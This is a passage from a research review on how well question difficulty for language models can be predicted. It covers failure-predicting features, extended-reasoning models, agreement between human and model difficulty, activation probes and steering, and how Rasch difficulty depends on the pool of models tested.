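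Kordi and colleagues also capped each answer at 256 tokens. Solutions to competition problems can easily be longer, so the cap may have caused some of the failures on harder problems by cutting answers short. Both models were versions that answer without extended reasoning, so the check does not cover models that write thousands of tokens before answering.

The features that predict failure seem to vary more between models than the order of difficulty does. In Srivatsa and Kochmar's tests, mathematical features worked best for Llama2-13B and world knowledge for Mistral-7B, while the best classifiers for the other two models used wording features, with or without mathematical ones. Combining all the features did not give the best results.

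They also trained classifiers on the problems that all four models always solved or all four never solved. A random forest scored 0.80 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to solved and failed problems, compared with 0.55 to 0.74 for the individual models. The features may therefore describe shared difficulty better than the weaknesses of one model, although problems on which all four models agree are also more extreme and easier to classify.

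Further training can change which questions a model fails. Kordi and colleagues trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one difficulty group at a time. Accuracy rose most on questions about as hard as the training questions. Training on hard questions often improved accuracy on other hard questions but not on easy ones, where accuracy stayed the same or fell. On BBH, for example, Qwen2.5-14B did worse on the easy questions after training on the hardest group. A difficulty ranking estimated from ordinary open models may therefore be inaccurate for a model trained mainly on hard problems.

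### Models that reason at length

The 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues includes six models that reason at length before answering: o1, o1-mini and four small Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the AUROC of the demand-based predictor for nine of the 15 models, on familiar and unseen benchmarks:

| Model | Reasons at length | Questions solved | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks | Loss |
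|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 71% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | No | 68% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | No | 65% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | No | 46% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| o1 | Yes | 84% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 77% | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | Yes | 75% | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | Yes | 56% | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
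| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | Yes | 35% | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.08 |

A shortage of very hard questions, to which Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the loss, cannot explain all of it. The 7B distilled model failed 44% of the questions, so there were plenty of failures to predict, yet its AUROC fell about as much as o1's. Llama-3.2-90B solved more questions than the 7B model, but its AUROC fell less than half as much.

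Extended reasoning may weaken the link between some demands and failure. On questions that depend on identifying relevant information or modelling other minds, models without extended reasoning generally levelled off around demand level 4, while models with it still solved some questions at the highest levels. The result for modelling other minds is based on only about 300 questions.

A model's ability to answer questions that require knowledge, by contrast, depended mostly on its size, and the small distilled models were weak at this. The need for specialist knowledge should therefore still predict failure in a small reasoning model, while the need for logical or quantitative reasoning predicts it less well than before. All six models date from January 2025 or earlier, and the four distilled ones belong to a single family, so the pattern may not hold for current systems.

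The length of a model's reasoning might also be a sign of difficulty. It rises with the amount of backtracking in logic puzzles, but on the hardest puzzles o1-preview's reasoning did not grow as fast as the backtracking, so length would understate their difficulty. A router that has to choose a model beforehand could not use length, because it is known only after the model has answered.

The length of a model's solution can also change when the question stays the same. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) studied Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. They found a direction in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that tracks how hard problems are for people, then shifted the activations along this direction while the model worked on 500 MATH problems.

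Steering the model towards "hard" made its answers longer and generally less accurate on medium and hard problems. Steering it towards "easy" made them shorter and more accurate at every level of difficulty. In one example, the model repeated a single word up to the output limit, both without steering and with strong steering towards "hard". With strong steering towards "easy", it wrote code and reached the right answer. Long output may therefore be a sign that a model is stuck in a loop rather than working through a difficult problem. The experiment covered one small model, and larger reasoning models may behave differently.

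### Agreement between people and models

Studies that compare people with models measure a question's difficulty for people by how many get it wrong, how hard they judge it to be, or how late schools teach the topic. These different measures account for some of the studies' conflicting results.

The survey by Ding and colleagues measured what people judge to be hard. Undergraduate and graduate students judged which question in a pair would be more difficult for an average high-school graduate, without solving either. Their agreement with the difficulty estimates was 94.2% on GSM8K, 73.4% on WinoGrande and 73.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

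These figures probably overstate the agreement, because the models used to estimate difficulty were themselves chosen to match human rankings. Ding and colleagues selected them for each dataset with a greedy search, which takes the best available option at each step. The paper describes only one survey, so the same votes were probably used both to select the models and to measure the agreement. With thousands of models to choose from and 100 pairs per dataset, some of the match could be due to chance.

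The survey also used only pairs whose average accuracy on the leaderboard differed by more than 10 percentage points. Ding and colleagues then ignored pairs whose difficulty estimates differed by less than the larger of the two estimates' margins of error.

Leaving out close pairs makes a modest correlation look stronger. If the pairs were random, 73.7% agreement on ARC would imply a correlation of about 0.68 between human judgments and the estimates. If the survey had left out the closest half of all pairs, a correlation of about 0.46 would produce the same agreement. The ceiling of 0.45 on R² for WinoGrande is probably too high for the same reason.

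Kordi and colleagues compared Rasch difficulty with labels assigned by experts and schools, and found much less agreement. For ARC, the labels were school grade, an expert rating from 1 to 3, the level in Bloom's taxonomy, and Depth of Knowledge, a similar scale that runs from recall to extended thinking. All four had only weak positive correlations with model difficulty. For MMLU-Pro, which labels questions as high-school or college level, the correlations between the human measures and model difficulty were mostly near zero or negative.

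They also list questions on which the labels and the models disagree most:

| Question | Label | Difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it the way it is already moving | Third grade | Hardest tenth |
| The smallest poll sample that gives a 2.5% margin of error | High school | Hardest tenth |
| A possible harmful effect of damming a river | Eighth grade | Easiest tenth |
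| A distinctive feature of high power impulse magnetron sputtering, a way of coating surfaces | Postgraduate | Easiest tenth |

The answer options explain some of these cases. The poll calculation gives 1,536.64, and the options include both 1536 and 1537, so a solver who knows the formula can still choose the wrong one by forgetting to round up. In the sputtering question, the right option mentions short, intense pulses, which a reader can guess from the words "high power impulse". The school level of a topic does not reflect such details.

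The two sets of results are compatible. The 94.2% comes from GSM8K, where people can see much of what makes a problem hard. They may well notice the number of solution steps, which also correlates with difficulty for models (0.49). Kordi and colleagues found their weakest relationships on other datasets, with labels that mostly record when students learn a topic or what kind of thinking it takes. A third-grade label does not mean that most third graders answer correctly. Labels with two or three levels also cannot distinguish between questions within a level, whereas the survey compared specific questions that were far apart in difficulty. Only ARC has both survey results and school labels, and the choice of models and pairs may explain much of the gap there.

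Neither study compares how often people and models fail the same questions. Wang and colleagues describe one that does, in which Park and colleagues (2024) gave test questions to 65 language models and fitted a Rasch model to the answers to estimate each question's difficulty. These estimates had a correlation of 0.35 with those from human test-takers.

The link between difficulty for people and for models can be stronger in mathematics. Ding and colleagues estimated the difficulty of competition problems from the percentage of contestants who solved them, and most of the six models they tested did steadily worse as difficulty rose. But on chess puzzles, whose difficulty came from the ratings of human players on the website Lichess, Claude 3 Opus did better on some of the harder puzzles than on easier ones. Ding and colleagues suggest that it had seen more chess in training.

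Some features also matter for models but not much for people, such as the type of reasoning in Sugawara and colleagues' reading questions.

### Reading difficulty from a model's internal states

Before steering their model, Lugoloobi and Russell tested whether a model's activations contain information about difficulty before it starts to answer. They used 60 models and 500 problems from each of three datasets. At each layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple regression that predicts a problem's difficulty from the activations. They trained on 80% of the problems and tested on the other 20%, five times over, and kept the best layer and position in the text for each model. The table shows the rank correlations between predicted and measured difficulty:

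| Problems | Whose results set the difficulty | Best model | Range over all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mathematics competitions | Contestants | 0.88 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Programming contests on Codeforces | Contestants | 0.81 | 0.52 to 0.81 |
| GSM8K | Language models | 0.58 | 0.37 to 0.58 |

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for people much better than difficulty for other models. Probes worked better on larger models for the human-labelled problems, but model size helped little on GSM8K.

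The comparison changes both the problems and the source of the labels, so it cannot show that the source is responsible. The competition problems range from a contest for middle-school students to the Harvard-MIT tournament, and a probe could do well just by detecting which contest a problem resembles. GSM8K problems are all of one kind, so the differences among them are subtler.

The GSM8K labels are also noisier, which limits how well any probe can predict them. On a scale from 0 to 1, Ding and colleagues give four example problems from GSM8K margins of 0.10 to 0.33, against 0.02 to 0.09 for four competition problems. The GSM8K labels are not purely model-based either, since Ding and colleagues chose the pool to match human judgments. A cleaner test would give the competition problems to many language models, then train probes on both the human-based and the model-based difficulties.

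Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked probe accuracy while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. They trained new probes on the version of the model saved after each of the 67 training steps. The probes for competition problems stayed about as accurate or improved, but the GSM8K probes got worse across the early and middle layers, by up to half.

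With the general trend over training removed, versions with better competition probes were also more accurate on MATH. For GSM8K probes the relationship was slightly negative, with a slope about a tenth as large. If the result holds for other models, estimates based on older models become less useful as a new model improves, while human success rates remain useful. However, the result comes from a single training run in which each version is nearly identical to the one before.

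### Judging difficulty for students

A model's activations can contain information about a question's difficulty even if the model rates difficulty poorly when asked. On the college admission questions of Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 rated as easy all of the easy questions, 89% of the medium ones and 57% of the hard ones. It rated none of the hard questions as hard.

More reasoning did not help. The table shows GPT-5's results at four settings for reasoning effort, on 217 test questions:

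| Reasoning effort | Agreement with real levels (weighted kappa) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Low | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| High | 0.22 | 0.47 |

Agreement fell by about half between minimal and medium effort, while the rank correlation hardly changed. GPT-5 therefore still ranked questions by difficulty with some accuracy, but it set the boundaries between easy, medium and hard too high for students. GPT-4.1 at its default setting had a similar rank correlation (0.50) and much higher agreement (0.45). Asking a strong model to rank questions might be more useful to a test writer than asking it for difficulty labels.

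Countable features predicted difficulty fairly well on the same questions. Wang and colleagues extracted 440 linguistic measures from each question and the explanation of its answer. A simple classifier using 40% of these measures reached a kappa of 0.55, against 0.58 for the best language model they prompted. Features of the text can therefore predict difficulty for people as well, though students do not see the explanation during the test.

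### What "hard" refers to when the solver changes

The Rasch model places a question's difficulty on the ability scale of whoever took the test. Wang and colleagues note that the same question can have a different difficulty for students in different grades. This is easy to handle if students or models differ only in overall ability, because the questions stay in the same order of difficulty. That order can change when they have different strengths.

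The demand levels of Zhou and colleagues make this easier to see. They estimate a model's ability on each scale as the demand level at which it solves half the questions. Unlike a Rasch difficulty, this number does not depend on which other models took part. Here are two made-up models and two made-up questions:

| Model | Question A: knowledge 4, logical reasoning 2 | Question B: knowledge 2, logical reasoning 4 |
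|---|---|---|
| Large model without extended reasoning (knowledge 5, logical reasoning 3) | Probably solves it | Probably fails |
| Small reasoning model (knowledge 3, logical reasoning 5) | Probably fails | Probably solves it |

No single order of difficulty fits both models. A Rasch fit still produces one, and that order depends on which models are in the pool. If most are large models without extended reasoning, question B comes out as harder, and an analysis of its features will attribute the difficulty to logical reasoning. If most are small reasoning models, question A comes out as harder, and the same analysis will attribute the difficulty to knowledge.
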